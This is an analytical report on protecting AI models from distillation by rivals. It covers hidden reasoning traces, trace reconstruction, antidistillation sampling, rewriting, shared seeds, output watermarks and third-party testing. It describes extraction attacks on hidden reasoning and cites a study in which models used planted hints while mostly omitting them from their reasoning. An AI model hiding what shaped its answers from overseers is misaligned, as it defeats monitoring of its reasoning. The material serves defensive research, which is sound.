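The American companies' own defences may have done more than the government's threats. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one anonymous person familiar with the matter told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Zhipu hadn't commented.

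### Terms for an agreed demonstration

A developer that wants to show its model to a rival can't count on the law to fill gaps in their agreement. The agreement should explicitly bar the rival from using the outputs to train, improve or grade any model. A clause that allows "evaluation only" may not be enough, because the third test in H.R. 8283 applies only to terms that specifically prohibit training. If a clause let the rival use the results "for research", the rival could claim that the owner had authorised the training.

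The agreement should also make the transcripts confidential, because a developer that hands them over without a duty of secrecy will struggle to claim them as trade secrets later. The secrecy can't be complete, since the rival's engineers need to report what they saw to their managers or government. The two sides could let the rival share scores and conclusions freely, restrict the transcripts to a few named testers who don't train models, and set a date for deleting them.

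The rival needs protection too. A thorough test involves many hard questions about one skill, perhaps while the rival is developing its own model. The bill would let officials infer an extraction attack from such signs. The two sides should therefore write down in advance how many questions the rival will ask, on what subjects and from which accounts.

An agreement would be hard to enforce, because the developer can't see what the rival trains on and a court would struggle to measure the damage. A fixed penalty would avoid that measurement, and an independent inspector with access to the rival's training records might detect a breach, but few leading laboratories would let one in. Two governments that don't accept each other's courts can't rely on a penalty clause. An agreement would still give them a specific promise to point to, which the Chengdu talks lacked, but a developer that doubts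 the promise will have to limit what the rival sees.

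## Hiding the reasoning behind answers and summaries

Most providers of leading models already hide the long reasoning a model produces before it answers. Users see only the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, which was asked for the number k that makes one combination of two vectors parallel to another. The summary lists the steps, such as setting up a proportion and solving it, without carrying them out. The answer is a derivation of a few lines that ends in −1/3. This model's summaries have a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter as long as the reasoning.

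OpenAI's post *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) explains that reasoning traces can contain information missing from the answer, which makes them especially valuable as training data. In February, the Frontier Model Forum had already named distillation from reasoning traces as one of the most urgent kinds. Ye and colleagues' comparison of bare and full solutions supports the companies' view.

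### What a rival can check without the reasoning

A rival that supplies 20 broken programs can test the model's repairs by running them, so a pass is just as convincing when the reasoning is hidden. The same is true of a maths problem with a single numerical answer, because a correct three-digit answer is unlikely to be a guess.

Multiple-choice questions work less well. With four options, a model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest gets about 48% right, and one that knows 80% gets 85% right. The strong model is then only 1.8 times as likely as the weak one to answer correctly, compared with 2.7 times in the bug test. The rival would need twelve correct answers in a row, instead of seven, to be equally sure. The reasoning might show which answers were guesses, but asking questions without options is simpler.

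Some work can't be checked without its reasoning. A mathematical proof consists of its argument, so a model that withheld the argument would have nothing to show. Similarly, an expert judging a legal opinion or a plan for an experiment needs to read the reasons. In these cases the model has to include its reasons in the answer, where a rival can train on them, and what stays hidden is mostly drafts and dead ends.

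A rival might also want the reasoning to catch cheating, since a trace could reveal that the model had recognised a question from its training data or had received help. But models often leave such things out, so a rival could read every trace and still miss a good deal. Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models chose those answers more than 99% of the time but mentioned the hints in their reasoning in under 2% of cases.

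### Training students on GPT-5.4 mini

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a student model can learn from answers and summaries. They put 10,000 questions from a public collection to GPT-5.4 mini. They then trained copies of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some on the answers alone and others on the answers and summaries.

A third group learned from reconstructed traces. Another model wrote these, having learned from an open model's reasoning to write steps that could have led to a given answer. The open model was either R1 or a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies directly on the open models' own traces, without using GPT-5.4 mini.

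The table gives each student's scores in per cent. MATH500 is the set of 500 competition problems on which DeepSeek tested R1's students. JEEBench has problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench (LCB) has programming problems.

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, LCB | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
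| Answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Traces reconstructed from both, using R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 | 52.4 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers, using R1 | 71.8 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 47.2 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| Traces reconstructed from both, using the small model | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
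| The small model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |

Training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers lowered both students' scores on all three tests, and training on answers with summaries lowered them much further. Summaries did less harm when R1 was the teacher and a Qwen model summarized R1's reasoning in a similar style and length. The Qwen student trained on those summaries scored 63.0% on MATH500, which is worse than with no training but far above the 19.8% it scored after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers with summaries.

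A student that solves 29% of programming problems before training and under 1% afterwards has probably stopped writing its programs in the form the test expects. Zhang and colleagues themselves blame differences in format for part of the weak coding results. If the students that learned from answers and summaries broke in this way, their scores are weak evidence of what the answers contained and a misleading baseline. For example, Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Llama reached 52.4% on MATH500 with reconstructed traces, compared with 16.4% with answers and summaries. That is a gain of 36 points, but the gain over the untrained Llama is only 10.

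### How much came from the hidden teacher

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding a model's reasoning may not protect its reasoning ability from theft. Testing this requires comparing the reconstructed traces with the open model's own traces, because a rival can get those without querying GPT-5.4 mini.

Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 with traces reconstructed using R1 and 72.2% with R1's own traces, a difference of 19 problems out of 500 that could be luck. Its two scores were identical on JEEBench, and on LiveCodeBench it scored four points higher with R1's own traces. Llama scored higher with R1's own traces on MATH500 (by seven points) and JEEBench (by four), and its coding scores were about equal. Overall, a rival that already had R1 gained little or nothing from GPT-5.4 mini, and one using Llama would have done better without it.

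The paper gives a good reason for this, which is that R1 is already about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini. R1 scores 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench, compared with 91.4% and 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini, and it leads by eight points on LiveCodeBench. Reconstructing a hidden teacher's reasoning adds little when a free teacher is just as good. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the hidden teacher is far ahead of the best open model the rival can use.

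The tests with the small model are meant to represent that case. Before training, Qwen scored 71.2% on MATH500 and 28.3% on JEEBench. Training on the small model's own traces lowered those scores to 63.2% and 19.7%, while training on traces that the researchers reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs with the small model's help raised them to 73.2% and 31.6%. Some of the 10- and 12-point difference between the two kinds of traces must have come from GPT-5.4 mini. But the rival would have gained only two or three points over the untrained Qwen on these tests, and lost three on coding. It is also hard to imagine a rival limited to such a weak open model, since anyone can download R1.

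The researchers ran the same experiments with R1 as the teacher, treating its reasoning as hidden. Because R1's traces are public, they could compare the reconstructions with the originals. On a measure of shared tokens from 0 to 100, traces reconstructed using the small model and summaries scored about 53. A Qwen model with no training for the task, given the question, answer and summary and asked to write the reasoning, scored 35, so a lot of the overlap is common vocabulary.

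The effect on the students is more informative, and it depended heavily on the summaries. Training on R1's real traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%. Traces that the small model helped reconstruct from answers and summaries raised it to 36.3%, about half the gain, while those reconstructed without summaries raised it only to 29.7%. Llama's MATH500 score rose from 42.1% to 59.6% with real traces, to 50.2% with reconstructions from answers and summaries, and to 44.8% with reconstructions from answers alone. Removing the summaries also lowered all six scores in the GPT-5.4 mini experiments. A developer could therefore reduce what a rival's model learns from a demonstration by leaving out the summaries, which the rival doesn't need to check an answer.

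Cost would not stop a rival from trying. Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 for their 10,000 questions. But a test of 50 skills with 20 tasks each has only 1,000 tasks, and they found that scores depended on the number of questions. With 5,000, Qwen reached 67.0% on MATH500, below its score before training, though it still gained ten points on JEEBench. With 15,000, it reached 80.8% on MATH500, the best result in the paper. Measuring how much of that result came from GPT-5.4 mini would require training another copy of Qwen on 15,000 of R1's own traces.

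Even the best students remained far weaker than the teacher, scoring 44.5% on JEEBench against its 85.1%. The students, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, were also much smaller than the models a leading laboratory would train, and the experiments didn't include reinforcement learning.

### Later attempts at reconstruction

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 repeated parts of this work and got poor results from Zhang and colleagues' method. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pre-trained and scored 15.0% on MATH500. After training on traces that Zhang and colleagues' method had reconstructed from the answers of three open Chinese models, it scored between 13.4% and 17.0%. This test was harder than the original because the reconstructing model was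 smaller and had no summaries to work from.

With Shen and colleagues' own reconstruction method, the same student scored between 27.6% and 33.2%. In all three cases it did slightly or considerably better than when trained on the teachers' real traces, which gave 23.0% to 27.4%. They also applied the method to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that hides its reasoning, and the student scored 6.4 points higher on MATH500 than one trained on Luna's answers alone. As with GPT-5.4 mini, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Luna and how much from the open models used in the reconstruction.

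Shen and colleagues warn that a student's gains don't prove that the method has recovered the teacher's original reasoning. Their student was also too weak for the results to reveal much about advanced skills. Its best score on GPQA was 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of its improvement elsewhere may be the familiar effect of a few worked examples on a model that had never learned to answer questions.

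In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples from coding sessions with Claude Fable 5, then tested it on short programming problems. When trained on Fable 5's real reasoning, taken from a public dataset, the model scored 64.6% on one test and 52.4% on another. When trained on the same answers with Wang's reconstructed reasoning, it scored 68.3% and 59.5%. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the teacher, it scored 59.2% and 60.1% using Wang's reconstructions, but only 3.7% and 6.6% using Zhang and colleagues' method. Wang has an interest in these results because the paper promotes a service that supplies reconstructed traces.

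These were single training runs, and the scores varied widely during training. The student that learned from Fable 5's real reasoning scored 66.5% on the first test early in training, 33.5% later, and 64.6% at the end. A lead of four or seven points over that student therefore doesn't establish that reconstructed reasoning is better than real reasoning. The collapse of the older method is large enough to take seriously, and it is consistent with the weak coding results in the original paper.

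Wang's experiments contain some evidence that the hidden teacher matters. Another copy of the student, trained on the reasoning and answers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, scored 47.0% and 24.6% on the two tests, 21 and 35 points behind the copy trained on Fable 5's answers and reconstructed reasoning. The reconstructing model had learned only from Qwen's reasoning, so Fable 5's answers are the most likely source of the difference. The second gap is probably exaggerated, because the student trained on Qwen3.8-Max had scored 52.1% on that test partway through training before its performance collapsed. Still, a stronger teacher's answers seem to have helped more here than in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with R1.

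This may be because the tasks were coding sessions, in which the user sees all the code the model writes and the commands it runs. Hiding the reasoning leaves most of that work visible, whereas a maths answer may be a single number. This format would therefore give a developer less protection when demonstrating a coding model than when demonstrating a maths model.

Invented reasoning can also damage a student that is already strong. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on reasoning by models that had seen the answer with training on reasoning by models that hadn't, and kept everything else the same. The student scored 16.2 points lower on MATH500 when the reasoning came from models that had seen the answer. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of working towards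 it. The student had scored 95.2% before this training and scored 95.1% after training on reasoning written without the answer, so it had nothing to gain from either kind. The paper tested models that hadn't been trained to reconstruct reasoning, so reconstructions by models trained for that task might do less damage.

### What the exact reasoning adds

Few people outside the leading companies can compare a leading model's hidden reasoning with its visible outputs. OpenAI did so in an internal study of coding and defensive cybersecurity. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student model, one on what a user normally sees (final responses, reasoning summaries and records of tool use) and the other on the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

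The version with the exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, that lead mostly disappeared after further training. The version with exact traces stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power that OpenAI tested, and the other version did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning, and that the computing power was what the student could use while working on a task.

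The results only partly support OpenAI's view that protecting its reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. A rival laboratory would use reinforcement learning, and after that stage the visible outputs were sometimes the better training data. But the rivals that worry OpenAI would also be willing to use a lot of computing power on a hard task, where the exact traces kept their advantage. OpenAI has a reason to publish results that justify hiding its reasoning, so a mixed result is more believable.

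*Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) trained students on detailed traces, minimal traces, and summaries written by models of two sizes, and found only small differences with no clear trend. One explanation it offers is that extra detail stops helping once a student has some minimum of reasoning to learn from. That contradicts Ye and colleagues' results on the AIME, possibly because the tasks differed in difficulty. A summary is probably enough for a problem that takes three steps, but a student needs to see a wrong turn to learn how to recover from one.

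All of this assumes that outsiders can't recover the hidden reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers reported in August 2026 that outsiders could do so for several companies' models, and Anthropic has since changed its service. In automated tests described in OpenAI's post, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are OpenAI's tests of its own product, and attackers will try methods that the tests didn't include. A developer that shows only answers and summaries in a demonstration is relying on defences that didn't work well until recently.

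### What honest users lose

Hiding the reasoning may do little to hinder a rival at a demonstration, but it hurts other users. O’Shei (2026), a software developer, objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise agents. He concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but calls it "often the first indicator that an autonomous process is going astray". If an agent decides to delete a folder it was told to leave alone, the decision may appear in its reasoning before the command runs, while a user who sees only the commands finds out after the files are gone.

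Anthropic's experiments with hints weaken this argument but don't refute it. A trace that omits the real cause of an answer three times out of four would be a poor safeguard by itself. But a warning that appears only some of the time still prevents some accidents, and it requires nothing extra from the user because the model has already written the text. Summaries keep part of the benefit if they include the alarming step, though users can't check whether they do.

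Hiding the reasoning also prevents outside safety testers from running tests that need it, as happened to Anthropic with OpenAI's models in the 2025 exercise. A rival that wants to know whether a model is safe, as well as whether it is strong, would have the same problem.

A developer could show a trusted customer more of the reasoning and give a rival at a demonstration only the answers, without even a summary. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that withholding summaries from the rival is worthwhile, since the summaries improved nearly every reconstruction and a rival with its own answer key doesn't need them to check the answers. This would achieve little for a model already on sale, because the rival could collect the summaries through an ordinary account, so it makes most sense for an unreleased model.

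## Outputs altered to make poor training data

A provider that shows users a model's reasoning can't hide it from a rival who signs up as a user. But it can change the text so that the answer stays correct while a student model trained on it learns little. Researchers have proposed doing this while the model writes, by steering its choice of words, or afterwards, by having a second model rewrite the reasoning. A more recent proposal doesn't alter the text each user sees, but makes a rival with many accounts receive the same answers repeatedly.

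### Choosing words that teach badly

At most points in a piece of reasoning, several next tokens would serve the reader equally well. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed that the teacher should favour the ones that would do a student the most harm. The developer doesn't know which model the rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It measures the proxy's loss on the task it wants to protect, such as school mathematics, and works out which small change to the proxy's weights would raise that loss fastest. It then shifts a copy of the proxy by a small amount ε in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at mathematics. Every possible next token v receives a score

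Δ(v) = [log p_copy(v) − log p_proxy(v)] / ε

which is high for tokens that the worse copy is more likely to write. The teacher picks v with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(v)/τ + λ × Δ(v))

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the effect. With λ at zero, the teacher writes as usual.

A developer can find tokens that would make a student worse by comparing a proxy for the student with a copy whose weights have been moved towards a higher loss. Training on a token moves the student's weights in the direction that makes that token likelier, and the damage depends on how closely this direction matches the one that raises the loss. Because this match is symmetric, the tokens that are likelier in the copy than in the proxy are also the ones that would do damage in training. The developer makes the copy once and then only has to run the two models at each step, instead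 of computing a separate gradient for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

In one published example, a school problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she has $95 and needs $5 more. Suppose the teacher has just reached $95 and is choosing its next word. The numbers in this table are invented and assume τ = 1.

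| Next word | Teacher's probability | λ × Δ | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 70% | −1 | 29% |
| "Wait" | 25% | 0 | 29% |
| "beverage" | 5% | +2 | 42% |

Now suppose the teacher has reached the answer and gives "5" a probability of 99.9% and the wrong answer "6" a probability of 0.1%. Even if "6" also scores +2, its probability rises only to 0.7%. The method has a large effect where the teacher gives several options similar probabilities and very little where one option is nearly certain, so the answer usually stays the same.

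The real transcript looks much like this. At a setting where the teacher solved 82.0% of the test problems, it worked through Betty's sums sensibly, apart from one slip that it corrected at once. Its closing lines began "Stingy Betty needs" and "beverage Stingy Betty needs", and it gave the right answer. A person can skip the stray words, but they strongly affect a student model's training. A word to which the student assigned a probability of one in 10,000 adds 9.2 to the loss, as much as nearly ninety words that it predicted with 90% confidence. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) likewise argues that badly predicted tokens dominate what a student learns, but its method deletes the teacher's talk to itself, which carries little information for a reader.

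Stronger settings produce worse text. When the teacher was down to 70.8%, its reasoning on a problem about a painter's sales consisted of the word "fiber" repeated, followed by an apology for not being able to help with painting charges. The teacher then solved the problem correctly.

### What the teacher loses

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. For comparison, they made the teacher's text noisier by raising its temperature. This made the student worse than it would have been without distillation only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%.

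This works better than noise, but it can still make the teacher much less accurate. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, tested the method with the same teacher and student on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Between the gentlest and the harshest of four settings, the teacher's score fell from 89.7% to 64.8%, slightly more than the student's, which fell from 61.0% to 38.6%. Running the proxy alongside the teacher also made generation about three and a half times slower.

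This loss of accuracy matters more to a developer trying to prove its model's strength than to most others. In the 20-task test, a model that solves 80% of tasks passes 97% of the time. If altering its outputs reduces its accuracy by a tenth, it solves 72% of tasks and passes 83% of the time. If the reduction is three tenths, it solves 56% and passes 28% of the time.

Dao and colleagues propose a variant that needs less computation. They use a proxy to train a small add-on to the teacher's last layer in advance, so the teacher doesn't need the proxy when it runs and is only about a fifth slower. At similar teacher accuracy, the student scored three to six points lower than with antidistillation sampling. They also tested an obvious countermeasure, in which the rival discards the fifth of the transcripts that its own untrained model predicts least well. At the harshest setting, this raised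 the student's score from 34.2% to 44.6% under the new method and from 38.6% to 41.3% under antidistillation sampling.

A rival can also keep training a student model after it has copied altered text. Javaheri and colleagues did this with small students, using reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on three mathematics tests, in per cent. The teacher was a larger Qwen model in each case.

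| Text the student copied | Qwen, 0.5 billion: after copying | After reinforcement learning | Llama, 3 billion: after copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses a tenth of its accuracy | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses three tenths | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |

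The paper's title says that such defences "easily break" after reinforcement learning, and in the smaller student the differences did vanish. But that student gained almost nothing even from the unaltered text, compared with reinforcement learning alone (40.6 against 40.3), so there was almost no gain for the alteration to remove. The larger student did gain from the unaltered text. With altered text it finished two or three points below a copy that had never seen the teacher's work. Javaheri and colleagues think this may only mean that the student had a worse teacher. The effect is the same for the developer, provided it can accept the loss involved. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept even the 10% loss, and gentler settings had no effect on the larger student.

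### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

The second approach lets the teacher write normally and then gives its reasoning to another model to rewrite. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, searched for the instruction that would do students the most harm. One language model proposed instructions, and the researchers scored each by fine-tuning three small proxy students on the rewritten text and measuring

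score = average over the proxies of (accuracy after unaltered text − accuracy after rewritten text)

After five rounds of proposals, the winner told the rewriter to use dense, technical vocabulary, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

The teacher was again the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the rewriter was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student that trained on the original reasoning scored 57.7% on GSM8K, and one that trained on the rewritten reasoning scored 8.6%. The teacher's score rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

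The rewriter was much stronger than the teacher and corrected its mistakes, which added about 22 points on the harder MATH problems. A verifier would have credited the teacher with the combined performance of both models, so such a demonstration can overstate the teacher's ability. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by having gpt-oss-120b rewrite its own reasoning. Its accuracy barely changed (93.5% to 93.3%), while the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%, a far better tradeoff than antidistillation sampling offers.

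It isn't clear why rewriting works so well. When the researchers asked the teacher to reason in obscure language from the start, the student learned about as much as from ordinary text, so difficult vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the rewriter drops or compresses steps that a student needs. The very low scores may also exaggerate the effect. The same Llama model scored 21.1% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning in tests by Javaheri and colleagues. Although the two teams tested differently, the student's 8.6% probably means that the rewritten text damaged it. A rival that saw its model get worse would discard the data and lose only the time it had spent.

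A rival can also discard the reasoning and keep the answers, which all these methods aim to leave correct. Copying the answers alone worked poorly, and the Llama student trained that way scored 5.2%. But the rival can use the answers to grade a student's attempts in reinforcement learning, or have a model reconstruct the reasoning from them, as Zhang and colleagues did.

A rival could also rewrite the altered text. Ma and colleagues ran the altered reasoning through a 2021 paraphrasing tool, and the student model did even worse because the tool broke up the structure of the argument. A serious rival would more likely give the question and the altered reasoning to a strong open model and ask for a plain, step-by-step solution. Ma and colleagues didn't try that, and Dao and colleagues list paraphrasing among the countermeasures they haven't tested. The students in both studies had at most 8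 billion parameters, and neither study trained them further with reinforcement learning after distillation.

Readers may lose more than the published scores suggest. Ma and colleagues had a Gemini model rate the text, and it gave the rewritten reasoning 3.83 out of 5, against 4.01 for the original. These scores reflect how easily a language model reads technical prose. The instruction was meant to make the text harder for non-specialists, but Ma and colleagues didn't ask any to rate it.

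### Giving every account the same luck

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, aim at rivals that spread their questions over many accounts. When a model picks a token, it in effect rolls dice, and the dice come from a seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Normally every request has its own seed. Under this method the provider sorts questions by meaning into thousands of groups and sets

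seed = f(group, number of questions this account has asked in that group)

where f is a secret function that never gives two different inputs the same seed. An account's third question about triangles therefore gets the same seed as any other account's third question about triangles. A person with one account notices nothing, since each answer has the same probabilities as before and is independent of the previous ones.

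If a rival has ten accounts and each asks the same 1,000 questions in the same order, the defence leaves it with the same 1,000 answers ten times over instead of 10,000 separate answers. In the simplest version, the paper gives bounds on the student's error that shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions per account, however many accounts the rival has. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times looser than it would be with independent answers.

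In the language experiments, a large Qwen model with its reasoning switched off answered ten versions of each training question. The researchers gave questions in the same group a shared seed 70% of the time, to allow for sorting errors. On GSM8K, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama student rose from 43.6% to 73.4% when it trained on ordinary answers and to 62.7% when it trained on answers with shared seeds. The paper's text reports a larger effect on GSM8K than its table supports. The defence did not reduce the teacher's performance, but across five pairings of student and test, the student kept between 56% and 81% of its usual gain.

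A rival could weaken the defence further by having each account ask about a different subject. Concentrating each account's questions in this way would make it easier to detect, which presumably deters large campaigns somewhat. The method gives no protection at an agreed demonstration, because a rival with one account gets independent, full-quality answers.

Shared seeds could even spoil a rival's test of how reliably a model solves a problem. A suspicious rival might ask the same question from 20 new accounts. If all 20 requests get the same seed, they produce the same answer, and a model that is right 80% of the time appears to be right either always or never. Diao and colleagues recognise that honest evaluators who use many accounts would also get less varied answers, and recommend that providers offer them access without shared seeds.

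### Should a verifier accept altered text?

A test can still be valid with altered reasoning if the rival checks only the answers, the developer says what it altered, and any model that rewrites the reasoning counts as part of the system under test. But such a rival doesn't need to see the reasoning. Withholding it gives the rival less to train on than altering it would, and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

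Altered text would be more useful as a defence where the rival has to read the reasoning, as with a proof or a legal opinion, but a verifier should reject it there. Dao and colleagues had graders check 100 altered solutions to GSM8K problems without knowing which method had produced them. The reasoning was valid throughout in 31 of the 50 solutions from antidistillation sampling and in 36 of the 50 from their own method. The graders saw no unaltered solutions, so some of the errors may have come from the teacher model itself. Still, someone testing whether the model can reason would find invalid arguments in about a third of the cases and could not tell whether the model or the defence had caused them. Dao and colleagues call correct answers with incoherent working "anti-distillation hacking".

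Altering outputs secretly would be worse than altering them openly. A rival that found the word "beverage" in the middle of a sum might conclude that the model was weak or that the developer had tampered with the test, and would have reason to doubt the rest of the results.

Altered reasoning seems better suited to a public service whose provider wants ordinary customers to see some of how the model works but doesn't need them to rely on every step.

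### Marks that survive training

A developer can also watermark its model's outputs so that it can recognise a student model trained on them. Watermarks began as a way to tell whether a model had written a given text. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the previous token and a secret key determine a "green" list of, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours tokens on the list. A thousand tokens of ordinary text should contain about 250 green ones, give or take 14. If a text has 350, the excess is about seven times that variation, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

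Sander and colleagues reported in 2024 that such a mark is "radioactive". According to Diao and colleagues' summary, a student trained on watermarked text carries traces of the watermark, which statistical tests can detect even when only a small part of the training data was marked. A developer with the key can therefore collect the student's output and count the green tokens. A 2026 method by Xu and colleagues similarly adds a recognisable fingerprint as the teacher generates text.

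Ma and colleagues got poorer results with the 2023 scheme. It never detected the two Llama students they tested, even after 20 questions, though it detected a Qwen student 88% of the time. It also cut the teacher's GSM8K score from 88.8% to 71.2%. Twenty short answers may be too little text for a statistical test.

Their own mark is a meaningless statement, such as "x137 = 666", which the rewriter inserts into one in ten of the teacher's solutions. If a suspect model later completes "x137 =" with 666, it has almost certainly trained on those solutions. With 20 questions, the test identified all three students in at least 99% of trials and wrongly flagged models that hadn't trained on the text in at most 2%. Unlike the backdoors that Mansurov and colleagues tested, this mark transfers to students through copied text, because the text contains both the trigger and the response.

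The mark also survived paraphrasing, a filter that deleted the text around every equals sign, and a method designed to remove watermarks. All three made the student worse at mathematics. A strong model told to delete any statement irrelevant to the problem might work better, since "x137 = 666" has nothing to do with a word problem about a wallet. Reinforcement learning after the copying might also remove the mark, but the experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning.

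A mark in a finished model is direct evidence that the model was trained on marked text. Account records can't provide that evidence. But like a model's claim to be Claude, the mark doesn't show how much the model gained, and the developer may have got the marked text through a reseller or the web.

An agreed demonstration avoids much of that confusion, because the developer can use a mark that appears nowhere else. If the rival's next public model completes the mark, somebody trained on those transcripts, so the developer has a way to detect a broken promise not to train on them. It is unknown whether so small a sample would leave a detectable trace. Ma and colleagues' student models were trained on roughly 500 marked solutions, and a 20-task test marked at the same rate would contain two. The developer could mark every solution, but the rival would then have more chances to notice. If the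 rival keeps the model for its own use, the developer can't query it.

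## Showing a score and withholding the answers

If a developer reports only how many tasks its model solved, rivals never receive the transcripts and can't train on them. The developer therefore has no reason to alter, mark or shorten the transcripts.

A rival that learns only that the model passed 17 of the 20 tasks receives at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, because a score out of 20 has 21 possible values. The transcripts of the same test hold 400,000 tokens, or some 13 million bits before compression, about three million times as much. The score is still strong evidence of the model's ability, since a model that solves 80% of such tasks gets exactly 17 right in about a fifth of tests, while one that solves 30% does so about once in two million. But the rival can't use the score to train a student model, because a grade is useful for training only when it refers to the student's own attempts.

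The rival has to believe the reported score. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer with a weak model could get someone to report a false pass. A reported pass is then only about 86 times as likely from the strong model as from the weak one, instead of 750 times. A rival that initially saw a one in ten chance that the model was strong ends up 91% sure instead of 99%. A longer test couldn't raise the ratio above 100, because the 1% chance of a false report would remain.

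### A tester both sides trust

The usual way to make a score believable is to let somebody else run the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access to the model and could compare it directly with earlier ones because it had been running the same cyber tests since 2023.

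AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Together, the results 3 out of 10 and 22 out of 32 take under nine bits to write down. The post quotes nothing that the model wrote, but a rival can see from its chart of steps completed against tokens spent that the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

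AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, because the practice network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The score is also imprecise, since with 3 successes in only 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

To interpret a score, a rival also needs to know which version of the model was tested and how much was spent on computing. In a later round, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. Two identical models would show a gap at least as large as the one between these versions about a quarter of the time, but the newer version also finished a second exercise that the earlier one never had. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of puzzles, and 88% with an estimated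 $20,000 of computing per task. One of the versions that OpenAI later released scored 53%.

The tester still has the transcripts. Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each could total a billion tokens, twice the size of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, although much of that is presumably program output and repeated context. A rival that couldn't get the transcripts from the developer could try to steal them from the tester. The developer can lower this risk by having the tester work on the developer's premises and take away only the results.

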